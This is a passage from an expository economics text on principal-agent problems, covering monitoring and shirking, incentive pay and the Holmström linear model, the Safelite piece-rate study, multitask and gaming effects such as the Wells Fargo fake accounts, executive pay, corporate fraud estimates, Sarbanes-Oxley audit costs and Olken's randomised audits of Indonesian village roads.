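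Many workers cannot afford such a fee, and it would have to be largest where shirking is hardest to detect. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider it a more fundamental problem that the employer can accuse an honest worker to keep his money. Outsiders usually find it even harder than the employer to tell whether he shirked, so a court may be unable to help him. Wages that rise with seniority have the same weakness. The young worker accepts less than he produces in return for more later, which gives the firm a reason to dismiss him just before the higher pay begins. An employer who did this often might find it hard to recruit, but applicants seldom know why earlier workers left.

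Agents who have no money can sometimes offer other security, at a cost. Bowles and Jayadev describe how merchants in the American South after emancipation lent to poor farmers against their growing cotton, which the merchants could seize if the farmers did not repay. Food crops would have earned the farmers substantially more, but were no use as collateral.

### Checking in practice

The theory predicts that people will shirk more when their employer checks less. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this in an experiment with employees who telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. The employer paid them partly by the number of pledges they reported, which gave them a reason to invent pledges, and called some of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied the rate of checking. A significant fraction of the employees cheated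 when they were less likely to be caught, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all.

Employees' responses were related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general. This relationship is harder to interpret because the experiment varied the checks but not the treatment. Good treatment may make people more honest, or honest people may take a kinder view of their employer.

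If a firm cannot tell which workers would shirk, whether it should supervise them all depends on how many would. Suppose each shirker costs it 300 a month in lost output, and preventing shirking costs 200 per worker in supervision and rents, as in the earlier example. For 100 workers, prevention would cost 20,000. It would save 30,000 if all of them would otherwise shirk, but only 15,000 if half would, in which case the firm would do better to supervise no one. Supervising everyone is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds would otherwise shirk.

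Cheaper detection changes this calculation, as Baker and Hubbard's study of trip recorders in trucks illustrates. According to Bowles and Jayadev, company drivers liked to drive faster than the speed that kept costs lowest and to take longer breaks. The recorders gave companies proof of a driver's speed, so they could include speed in his contract. Before recorders, drivers who owned their trucks competed successfully on the runs where drivers' and companies' interests differed most. These owner-drivers' market share fell after recorders arrived, which suggests that they had owned trucks partly because drivers were hard to monitor. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because companies chose whether to install recorders, and those with the most to gain had more reason to do so.

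Suppose a recorder cuts the cost of supervision in the earlier example from 500*p* to 125*p*. The firm now chooses *p* = 0.4 and spends 50 on supervision and 50 on rent, so its total cost halves from 200 to 100. Half of the saving comes from lower spending on supervision, and the other half comes out of the worker's rent. A firm may therefore buy a monitoring device that costs the economy more than it saves. If the recorder cost 75 a month, the firm would still gain 25, but the economy would spend 75 to save 50.

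There is also evidence that the size of the rent matters. Bowles and Jayadev cite studies by Bowles and others in which American workers went on strike less when they had more to lose by leaving their jobs. In these studies, changes in the rent also accounted for a significant part of the slowdown in US productivity growth in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But much else in the economy changed in those years, so the studies are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the rent directly.

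### Layers of supervisors

An owner can watch only a few people herself. In a larger firm she has to watch supervisors who watch others, and some of what she wants is lost at each level. Oliver Williamson modelled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). If each person carries out a fraction *α* of what his superior intends, only *αⁿ* of the owner's intention remains after *n* levels.

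Suppose each person directs five others and carries out 90 per cent of what his superior wants.

| Levels below the owner | Employees | Front-line workers | Share of the owner's intentions carried out | Useful work per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 155 | 125 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 780 | 625 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Useful work per employee falls because more of the staff are supervisors and the front-line workers do less of what the owner wants. At some size, another level costs more than it adds, which is how Williamson explained why firms do not grow indefinitely. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on *α*. If *α* were 0.99, a firm with four levels would still carry out 96 per cent of the owner's intentions.

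Some of this loss would occur even in a firm full of loyal people. A branch manager summarises what his staff tell him, his own superior summarises the summaries, and the owner may never learn that customers dislike the new coats. Misunderstandings on the way down have a similar effect. Williamson's *α* combines such errors with the effects of divided interests, so the whole loss should not count as agency cost. (The supervisors' own reasons to look away are a separate problem, which also applies to other kinds of monitor.)

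The owner could remove a level of supervision by having each supervisor direct ten people instead of five. But each supervisor would then have half as much time to watch each person. If this halved the chance of catching a shirker, the rent needed to keep each worker diligent would double.

### When checking reduces effort

Closer supervision can reduce effort if employees who work harder than required stop doing so when they feel distrusted, or if employees neglect whatever the employer does not check. The condition *pR ≥ e* leaves out both effects, so it implies that closer supervision can only increase effort.

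*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, tested the second possibility. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and in some cases checked their work and penalised mistakes. They did not check whether the students arrived on time or stole coins. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, as expected if *p* has no effect without a large enough *R*. It also made students substantially less punctual, whether the penalties were harsh or mild. About 10 per cent of the students stole coins, whether or not their work was checked.

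The best-known laboratory evidence is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). Each agent received 120 points and chose how many to pass to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or force him to pass at least a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the experiment. An entirely selfish agent would pass nothing if free and the minimum if forced, so if all agents were selfish, the principal would always gain by forcing them.

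| Minimum the principal could impose | Average passed by free agents | Average passed under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents passed less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. With low minimums, the principal lost more in goodwill than they gained from selfish agents, while the highest minimum more than made up for the loss. An employer who applied this result would either trust people or control them firmly.

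Later work supports a weaker version of this advice. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, which first appeared in 2012, repeated the two lower minimums four times with 476 people in total. Control again made some agents less generous, but usually not by enough to make it backfire. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online register of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The game also differs from supervision because the minimum enforces itself and nobody watches the agent. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a visible act of distrust, not how they behave under a supervisor they see every day.

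In *Adverse effects of control*, Herz and Zihlmann (2025) hired remote workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and introduced a control mechanism after the working relationship had begun. Performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks, while simple ones were unaffected. The decline came mostly from people who had seemed to work for reasons other than money before the control began, and whom the employer therefore had little need to control. The size of the effect may not carry over to office careers, because these were short-lived jobs with an anonymous employer.

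Suppose this reaction leads each willing worker in the earlier example of a firm with 100 workers to produce 60 less a month when supervised. Supervising everyone then pays only if more than 72 per cent of the workers would otherwise shirk, up from 67 per cent.

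## Pay tied to results

An owner who pays her shop manager for results doesn't have to watch him work, only measure what the shop earns. But earnings also depend on luck, so tying his pay to them makes him carry risk, and most people want compensation for that. How much of his pay should depend on results is therefore a trade-off between motivating him to work and limiting the risk he carries.

### How large the share should be

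Suppose output is *x = a + ε*, where *a* is the manager's effort and *ε* is luck, which averages zero. The owner pays him a fixed sum *f* plus a share *b* of output. The burden of his effort is *ca²/2*, so each extra unit adds more than the last, and *c* sets how fast the burden grows.

Two more quantities describe the risk. The variance of luck, *σ²*, is the average squared distance between actual output and its expected level. The manager's dislike of risk is *r*, and he values uncertain pay at its average minus *r/2* times its variance. If *r* is 1, pay with a variance of 1 is worth 0.5 less to him than the same average sum paid for certain. Since he gets a share *b* of the output, his pay has a variance of *b²σ²*, and the job is worth

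*f + ba − ca²/2 − rb²σ²/2*

to him. One more unit of effort earns him *b* and costs him *ca*, so he works until the two are equal, which gives *a = b/c*. A larger share makes him work harder, while the fixed sum has no effect on his effort.

The owner keeps *(1 − b)a − f*. If we add her gain to his, the payments between them cancel, and the joint surplus is

*a − ca²/2 − rb²σ²/2*.

Raising *b* slightly adds *(1 − b)/c* to the surplus through greater effort and takes away *rbσ²* through greater risk. The surplus is largest when these are equal, so

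*b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)*.

The surplus is then *b/2c*. Both sides want this share, because they can use the fixed sum to divide the surplus however they like. Bengt Holmström derives the same formula in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016).

With *c* = 1 and *rσ²* = 1, the manager's share is 0.5. He supplies 0.5 units of effort at a cost of 0.125, and the risk costs him another 0.125, so the joint surplus is 0.25. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage for supplying a full unit, and the surplus would be 0.5. Hidden action therefore reduces the surplus by 0.25, half of it from the risk he bears and half from the effort he doesn't make.

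| *rσ²* | Manager's share | Cost of risk | Loss from lower effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Halving the variance from the level in the example raises the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.33, so this improvement in measurement is worth at most about 0.08. If better accounts would cost 0.1, the owner should keep the ones she has. When results are very noisy, she gives the manager only a small share, and most of the loss comes from his reduced effort.

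The formula predicts weaker incentives in riskier work, but the evidence is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for the prize, cites studies of executives that found weaker incentives where risk was higher, and others that found the opposite or no relationship. One reason may be that people who don't mind risk choose risky work. Ackerberg and Botticini found this among tenant farmers in Renaissance Italy, and once they allowed for it, the contracts fitted the theory.

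The model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with output. A bonus for reaching a monthly target would be as easy to write down, but it encourages gaming. A salesperson who has already reached her target has a reason to delay her next sale until the following month, and so does one who has no hope of reaching it. Holmström points out that with a constant commission, one more sale is worth the same to a salesperson however much she has already sold.

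### Selling the business to the agent

If the manager does not mind risk, *r* is zero and his share is 1. This is the fixed-rent arrangement described at the start, which removes the agency cost. He could also pay the rent all at once by buying the shop.

If he does mind risk, with *rσ²* = 1, owning the shop would still lead him to supply a full unit of effort, producing 1 at a cost to him of 0.5. But the risk would cost him the other 0.5, leaving no surplus. In this example, selling him the shop is no better than paying him a fixed wage and getting no effort.

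The manager also needs the money to buy the shop. If he borrows most of the price and the shop fails, the lender takes most of the loss, so he is again running a business with other people's money. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that investors will therefore not back a manager unless he can put in enough of his own money. This is possible for a taxi or a corner shop, but hardly anyone could do it for an airline.

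### Choosing what to measure

The owner can also reduce the noise by using more information. According to Holmström's informativeness principle (1979), a further measure is worth including in the agent's pay if and only if it reveals something about what he did that the existing measures do not.

Pay can usefully depend on a measure the agent doesn't control. Suppose the weather causes half the variance in the shop's sales. If the owner adjusts the manager's pay for rainfall, she halves the noise, and the surplus rises to 0.33 as before. Comparing his sales with those of other shops on the street works similarly, because the same rain keeps their customers at home.

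Some measures look relevant but add no information about what the agent did. Holmström gives the example of a householder who can take precautions against burglary but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is evidence that he was careless, but the insurer learns nothing more about his precautions from the size of the loss. The best policy therefore makes him pay a fixed amount after any burglary and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

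The principle doesn't account for the cost of collecting information, and it can mislead when an agent has several tasks. Paying colleagues based on their relative performance filters out luck that affects them all, but it also gives them a reason not to help each other.

### What happened when a firm paid by the piece

All this assumes that people work harder when extra output earns them more. (This is less clear for AI agents, whose response to incentives depends on training, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI*.) The best-known test of this assumption comes from Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens across the United States. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent when Safelite switched from hourly wages to piece rates, and that profits rose too. About half the increase in output came from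 the average worker doing more, and the other half from a change in who worked there.

A working-paper version, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), describes the change in detail. New managers moved the installers to piece rates in stages during 1994 and 1995. An installer earned about $20 for each piece of glass he fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Safelite's computers already recorded how much glass each person fitted, mainly to help manage stock, so measuring output cost little extra. The records covered 3,707 installers over 19 months.

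Most installers worked under both systems, so Lazear could compare the same person's output before and after the change. In this version of the paper, where his estimates were lower than the published ones, output rose by 36 per cent overall and by 20 per cent for a given worker. The 20 per cent cannot come from hiring better people. Most of the remaining gain reflects changes in the workforce, because piece rates gave fast workers more reason to stay.

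Sick leave shows the same effect. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 per cent, but individual workers took about as much sick leave as before. People who were often off sick left, and the company hired people who were absent less.

Selection can matter this much because people in the same job differ a great deal. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) cites a study of supermarket cashiers without performance pay in which those at the 90th percentile were 21 per cent more productive than those at the 10th.

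Safelite probably gained more than the economy did. If a fast installer came from a rival, the rival lost his output. The extra work by existing staff was a real gain, but they had to put in more effort. Their pay rose by 9.6 per cent, about half as much as their output did.

Safelite chose where to introduce piece rates first, starting in places where wages were lower, and it had recently changed its management. Comparing the same worker over time removes differences between people, but not the effects of other changes that may have reached a branch at the same time as piece rates. A field experiment in a tree-planting firm, also described by the Royal Swedish Academy, found that piece rates raised productivity by more than 20 per cent. Only nine planters took part, but the researcher randomly assigned them to the two kinds of pay.

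Piece rates suited windscreen installation partly because bad work was easy to detect, since a badly fitted windscreen usually broke quite soon. When a customer complained, Safelite gave the repair to a randomly chosen worker at the same shop, who did it without pay. The workers there knew who had fitted the faulty windscreen and pressed careless installers to improve or leave.

Freeman and Kleiner (2005), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a firm that made the opposite change, giving up piece rates in the 1990s under pressure from foreign competition. Profits rose there too, although productivity fell. The firm reorganised production at the same time, so the effect of pay alone is uncertain. Still, the case shows why output per worker is a poor guide to whether piece rates are worthwhile. Lazear concluded that the method of pay matters, but did not claim that piece rates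 are always better.

### When the agent has several tasks

People in less routine jobs, including teachers, doctors and lawyers, also respond to performance pay, according to Hoffman and Stanton. But much of the work in these jobs is hard to measure. Teachers who are paid for their students' test results, for example, have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not cover.

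Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, showed that the best contract in such cases may contain no incentive pay. Their example is a contractor working on someone's home. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and does not mind how he divides it between speed and care. If the owner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all his attention into speed, because care earns him nothing extra.

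Suppose the contractor will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours on care. If the owner asks him to divide his time equally, the job is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If she adds a bonus for speed, he may work ten hours, but he will spend them all on speed, and the job will be worth 10 × 0 = 0. Paying for speed is a mistake here because care is hard to measure, even if speed is measured perfectly and the contractor does not mind risk.

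The result is so extreme because the model assumes that an hour on either task is equally tiring and that a job done without any care is worthless. A real contractor would probably not abandon all care for a small bonus. If he likes doing careful work, or can work somewhat faster without neglecting the details, a modest bonus may still be worthwhile. The model also assumes he will do a useful amount of work for a fixed wage. If he would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would get the owner nothing either.

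An employer can get more care by paying for it, even if she can measure it only poorly, or by paying less for speed. She can also divide the work, and Holmström and Milgrom recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. A factory might pay machine operators by the piece and give maintenance to someone on a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated. In teaching, for example, it is hard to see how one person could teach the facts while another taught pupils to think about them.

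Experiments have found the predicted shift in effort. In one described in the Royal Swedish Academy's survey, Chinese factories introduced piece-rate bonuses, and output rose while quality fell. In another, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for tests, but there was little sign that they taught the subject better. A study of pay across American industries found that piece rates were common in jobs with a narrow routine, while jobs with varied duties more often paid a fixed salary.

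Balancing incentives can also mean tying pay more closely to results. Some petrol stations also repair cars, which takes staff time away from selling petrol. The oil company cannot weaken the station's reason to do repairs, so it has to make selling petrol more rewarding. Margaret Slade found that contracts for petrol sales depended more on performance at these stations than at those with convenience stores, whose customers tend to fill up anyway.

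### When the agent can fake the result

Incentive pay can also lead an agent to produce results that have no value. Suppose a salesperson can raise her figures by making real sales, *a*, or fake ones, *m*. Real sales cost her *a²/2* and fake ones *km²/2*, where *k* is larger if faking is harder. Her employer cannot tell them apart and pays *b* for each. She makes *b* real sales and *b/k* fake ones. To keep things simple, assume that she does not mind risk and that a fake sale does no damage beyond the trouble of making it. The best commission is then

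*b = 1/(1 + 1/k)*.

This is the earlier formula with *1/k* in place of *rcσ²*, so easier faking weakens incentives in the same way as more noise. If faking is as easy as selling, *k* is 1, the commission is 0.5 and half of the reported sales are fake. If faking is four times as hard as selling, *k* is 4, the commission is 0.8 and a fifth are fake. The employer tolerates some faking because a commission low enough to stop it would also stop real sales.

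Fake sales at the American bank Wells Fargo did much more damage than this model assumes. Holmström writes that the bank strongly rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. The business grew and was very profitable for years. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers began opening accounts without customers' knowledge, and these empty accounts counted towards bonuses just as real ones did.

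The fake accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each, according to Brian Tayan (2016), whom Holmström cites. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, about 70 times what it had earned from the accounts. Thousands of employees resigned or lost their jobs, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, eventually resigned. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost it far more than the penalties.

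It is unclear how much of this was due to bonuses. The employees who faked accounts described excessive pressure to perform, and a person who fears losing her job for missing a target may cheat even if her pay is fixed. Something similar happened in Atlanta's public schools, where test results had come to matter a great deal. Investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and said 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. In both cases, the employer judged people by a figure they could alter themselves.

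### Executive pay

Shareholders see little of how chief executives perform their many tasks, but they can see the share price, and a typical chief executive's pay depends strongly on it. Economists disagree about whether this pay makes executives act in shareholders' interests or is partly an agency rent that executives obtain because nobody controls them properly.

An executive with no stake in the company loses nothing when he wastes its money, which is the case for tying his pay to the share price. In 1990 Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found that chief executives' pay changed very little when the value of their companies changed, and they worried that this encouraged spending on things like corporate jets. But an executive whose pay depends strongly on the share price can still have little reason to avoid such spending. One who owns $20 million of shares in a $20 billion company loses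 $2 million if the price falls by a tenth, which probably matters a great deal to him. But he owns only a thousandth of the company, so a $10 million jet costs him $10,000.

Lazear (2002), in *Output-based Pay*, doubted that tying pay more closely to profits would solve this. Doubling the executive's stake in the example would require another $20 million of shares, and the jet would still cost him only $20,000. The stake has more influence on large decisions, since a bad takeover that destroys $1 billion of value costs him $1 million even with the original stake. The formula for *b* also implies that his share should be tiny, because a large company's value can swing by billions and he could not bear much of that risk.

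Those who see executive pay as a rent point out that companies often pay executives for luck. When oil prices rise, almost every oil company makes large profits, however good its chief executive is, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains. The informativeness principle implies that shareholders should compare their company's results with those of other oil companies and reward the chief executive only for the difference. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that many companies did not make this adjustment. Companies with a dominant shareholder paid executives less for luck, which suggests that executives elsewhere had some influence over their own pay.

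Holmström accepts that companies should often filter out luck, but he defends some of the exceptions. An oil executive decides how much to invest in new wells, and the right amount depends on the price of oil. If his pay didn't depend on the price at all, he would have less reason to get that decision right. This could explain why an oil company doesn't remove all the luck from his pay. It doesn't obviously explain why companies with a dominant shareholder remove more of it, unless those companies also differ in other ways.

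Executive pay can be high and reward the wrong things even when executives don't control their boards. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that companies competing for talented executives can drive up rewards for short-term results, at the expense of long-term investment. All of the companies may end up with these incentives even if each bargains as hard as it can for its shareholders.

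Share-based pay also gives executives a reason to manipulate results. Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon found in 2006 that executives whose pay depended more on share and option values manipulated short-term earnings more, and sold unusually large amounts of shares and options in years when they had pushed earnings up. Making executives wait longer before they can sell should reduce this manipulation. Holmström thinks that companies in the 1990s clearly let executives sell too soon, and that the waiting periods in 2016 may still have been too short.

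The studies of actual pay described here are all at least twenty years old, and contracts may have improved since. Their findings fit a mixture of the two views better than either alone, since the same shares can give an executive a reason to avoid a bad takeover and also reward him when the oil price rises. Pay for luck, like other rents, is mostly a transfer, but cancelling an investment that would have paid off in ten years is a loss to everyone.

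## Audits of companies and governments

Executives whose pay depends on the share price also prepare the accounts that investors use to judge what the shares are worth. Shareholders therefore have good reason to want someone else to check those accounts.

An auditor comes from outside, usually after the work is finished, and compares the agent's records with evidence the agent does not control, such as bank statements, the stock on the shelves or a supplier's copy of an invoice. This costs less than having a supervisor constantly watch the work and correct it as it happens, partly because a few days of checking can cover a whole year and partly because auditors usually look only at a sample. The agent does not know which items they will pick, so the prospect of an audit can keep him honest about all of them.

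As with supervision, an audit deters a selfish agent only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what he gains by cheating. Suppose the shop manager can pocket 100 by writing a false invoice, and an auditor checks 50 of the year's 1,000 invoices. The auditor has a 5 per cent chance of checking the false one, so the penalty must exceed 2,000 to deter him. If the manager writes ten false invoices, he gains 1,000, and the chance that the auditor checks at least one rises to about 40 per cent. A penalty of 2,100 would therefore deter him from writing one false invoice but not ten, because the expected penalty for ten is only about 850. Penalties need to grow with the amount stolen, which is possible with a fine but not with dismissal.

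After picking a false invoice, the auditor still has to recognise that it is false and report it, and someone has to punish the manager. If each of these three steps happens 80 per cent of the time, the chance of punishment for one false invoice falls from 5 to about 2.6 per cent, and the penalty needed rises from 2,000 to about 3,900.

### What companies pay for audits

Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, paid a record $18.7 billion in audit fees for the 2025 financial year. According to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), 6,674 companies reported fees, so the average was about $2.8 million. The total was roughly 0.06 per cent of US national output. Larger companies pay less relative to their revenue. FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, puts audit fees at 0.116 per cent of revenue for companies with revenues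 between $1 billion and $5 billion, and at 0.057 per cent for those with higher revenues.

Part of this money pays for work that Congress required in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 of the Act requires the managers of every public company to assess its internal controls once a year. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as having two people approve each payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from the auditor's test, as are many companies that have low revenues or recently went public.

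Nobody knows exactly what the test costs, because auditors charge a single fee for testing the controls and auditing the accounts. The US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it. The sample was not representative of all companies, and some of the companies in it had started paying for extra work the year before.

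Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which these costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with a single location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Companies and regulators disagree about whether the burden is growing. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that their fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. Officials at the auditors' regulator replied that the standard for this work had not changed since 2007.

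### How much fraud remains

The most widely quoted estimate of fraud losses comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, members estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud each year. ACFE applies this rate to world output to get a total of more than $5.5 trillion.

The 5 per cent is the opinion of people who examine fraud for a living. They know a great deal about how people commit it, but they see little of the organisations where no fraud took place. The estimate does not come from the 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers that the same report describes. Those cases caused losses of about $3.4 billion in total, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the global figure.

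Companies' own records give a much lower figure. *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), by ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, surveyed employees and directors about the fraud losses their companies knew of. These losses came to 1.07 per cent of revenue in 2023 and 1.06 per cent in 2024. Respondents also guessed the total for a typical company, including undiscovered fraud, and their median guess was 2.5 per cent. Directors guessed 2 per cent, employees 3 per cent, and outsiders such as consultants and regulators 4 per cent. The survey had only 396 usable responses, and people who work on fraud may be more likely to respond.

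#### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates undetected fraud without asking for opinions. When Enron collapsed in late 2001, suspicion fell on every client of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US public companies. These clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists also looked for fraud at these companies, as did investors who bet on falling share prices.

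If this scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, comparing them with other companies shows what share of fraud normally comes to light. For example, if fraud was exposed at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients but only 1 in 100 other companies, one in three frauds would normally be detected. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that started before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated that between 29 and 52 per cent of fraud normally comes to light, depending on how it is defined. Their best estimate was 33 per cent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 per cent.

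In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later discovered. Dividing this by the rate of detection suggests that about 10 per cent were committing it. ("Fraud" here means misleading investors in a way that led, or could have led, to a substantial legal settlement. Because the cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether the executives had intended to deceive anyone.)

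The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies had found Andersen about as rigorous as its rivals, and between 2004 and 2006 its former clients were no more likely than other companies to be caught committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny still missed some fraud, more than 10 per cent of companies were committing it.

Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost from earlier research. A company whose fraud is discovered loses about 25 per cent of its market value, mainly because customers, suppliers and investors no longer want to deal with it on the same terms. Companies whose accounts look manipulated but that have not been caught earn shareholders about 11 per cent a year less than similar companies. The weighted average of these two losses is 15.6 per cent. With 10 per cent of companies committing fraud, the expected loss is 1.6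 per cent of the value of all shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

This calculation may count some losses twice. The frauds in the data lasted almost two years on average, but a company suffers the 25 per cent loss only once, when the fraud comes to light. Spreading that loss over two years would reduce the estimate from 1.6 to about 1.2 per cent.

#### Why the estimates differ

The percentages are of different quantities, so the last column of this table converts them into dollars for a hypothetical company with revenue of $1 billion and shares worth $2 billion.

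| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Loss to the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE | Members' opinion of all fraud losses | 5% of revenue | $50 million |
| ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration | Losses that companies know about | About 1.07% of revenue | $11 million |
| ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration | Respondents' opinion of all fraud losses | 2.5% of revenue | $25 million |
| Dyck and colleagues | Known and hidden securities fraud | 1.6% of share value | $32 million |

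Known losses are lowest because they leave out undiscovered fraud. They also include fraud by outsiders, who are not the company's agents. Respondents to the 2025 survey thought the most likely kinds of fraud were online attacks, false payments by customers and cheating by suppliers, so known losses caused by employees and executives may be well under 1 per cent of revenue.

Dyck and colleagues measured fraud that misleads investors, which overlaps little with the fraud in ACFE's cases. Their figures exclude a cashier's theft of $50,000, for example, because it does not mislead investors. An executive who overstates profits can destroy much of the company's value when the truth comes out, even if he took nothing from it. Only 6 per cent of ACFE's cases involved false financial statements, but the median loss in these was $1 million, compared with $100,000 for theft or misuse of the employer's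 assets.

None of these figures is strictly a cost to the economy. Stolen money is a transfer, like an agency rent, and some customers who leave a disgraced company buy from its competitors instead. The economy does lose the effort people put into stealing and hiding the money, and the resources wasted on bad decisions based on false accounts, but no one has measured these losses separately.

#### How frauds come to light

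Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 report, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15 per cent, managers reviewing the books found 13 per cent, and external auditors found only about 2 per cent.

External audits can still be useful. Their main purpose is to establish whether the accounts as a whole are reliable, and the median fraud of $104,000 is too small to affect the accounts of a large company. The figures also leave out frauds that people decided not to attempt for fear of the auditors. But companies that rely on the annual audit to catch ordinary theft will miss most of it, and a safe way for employees to report their suspicions is probably cheaper.

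### Whether Sarbanes-Oxley is worth the cost

Dyck and colleagues used their estimates to work out how much fraud the Act would need to prevent to cover its cost. They put the cost of compliance in 2004 at $19.9 billion, or $3.8 million for each of 5,226 companies. Reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 per cent would save shareholders about $25 billion, so the Act would need to prevent only about one fraud in ten. They did not try to establish whether it did.

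Evidence on what the Act achieved is mixed. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* describes two early studies of share prices. In one, the companies least affected by the Act did better, while in the other the most affected did.

Comparing how often companies correct their accounts does not settle the question either. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.7 per cent of medium-sized companies subject to the auditor's test made a major correction each year, almost the same as the 2.5 per cent of exempt companies that were not newly public. These groups are more comparable than newly public exempt companies, at 4 per cent, and the largest companies, which had to take the test, at 1.5 per cent, because new companies differ from large established ones in many ways.

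The auditor's opinion is also a weak warning of accounting errors. GAO cites a study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls beforehand at only 34 per cent of them. At the rest, they had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

The test is harder to justify at small companies, which have less value to protect. Suppose the test costs a company $219,000 a year, and a fraud would destroy 15.6 per cent of the company's value. A company worth $100 million would break even if the test reduced its yearly chance of fraud by 1.4 percentage points. A company worth $2 billion would need a reduction of only 0.7 points, even if the test cost ten times as much.

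The SEC has come to different views on which companies to exempt. In 2011 its staff studied companies with between $75 million and $250 million of publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of protection for investors (Claims Journal, 2011). In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt every company with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares, and every newly public company for its first five years. The SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of companies would then be exempt, but that they account for only about 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares (Mondaq, *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*).

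The law professor George Georgiev (2026) opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal could leave most companies exempt indefinitely. The SEC's figures support a high threshold if the aim is to protect as much shareholders' money as possible for each dollar spent on audits, but they are less reassuring for someone with most of her savings in one small company.

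### Experiments with government audits

It is hard to measure what company audits prevent, because nearly all large companies have them. Governments have sometimes chosen at random whom to audit, so researchers can compare officials who expected an audit with those who did not.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but officials in some villages, chosen at random, were told before construction began that an audit was certain. When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to measure the rock, sand and gravel, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The gap was about 28 per cent in villages with the usual chance of an audit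 and about 19 per cent where an audit was certain.

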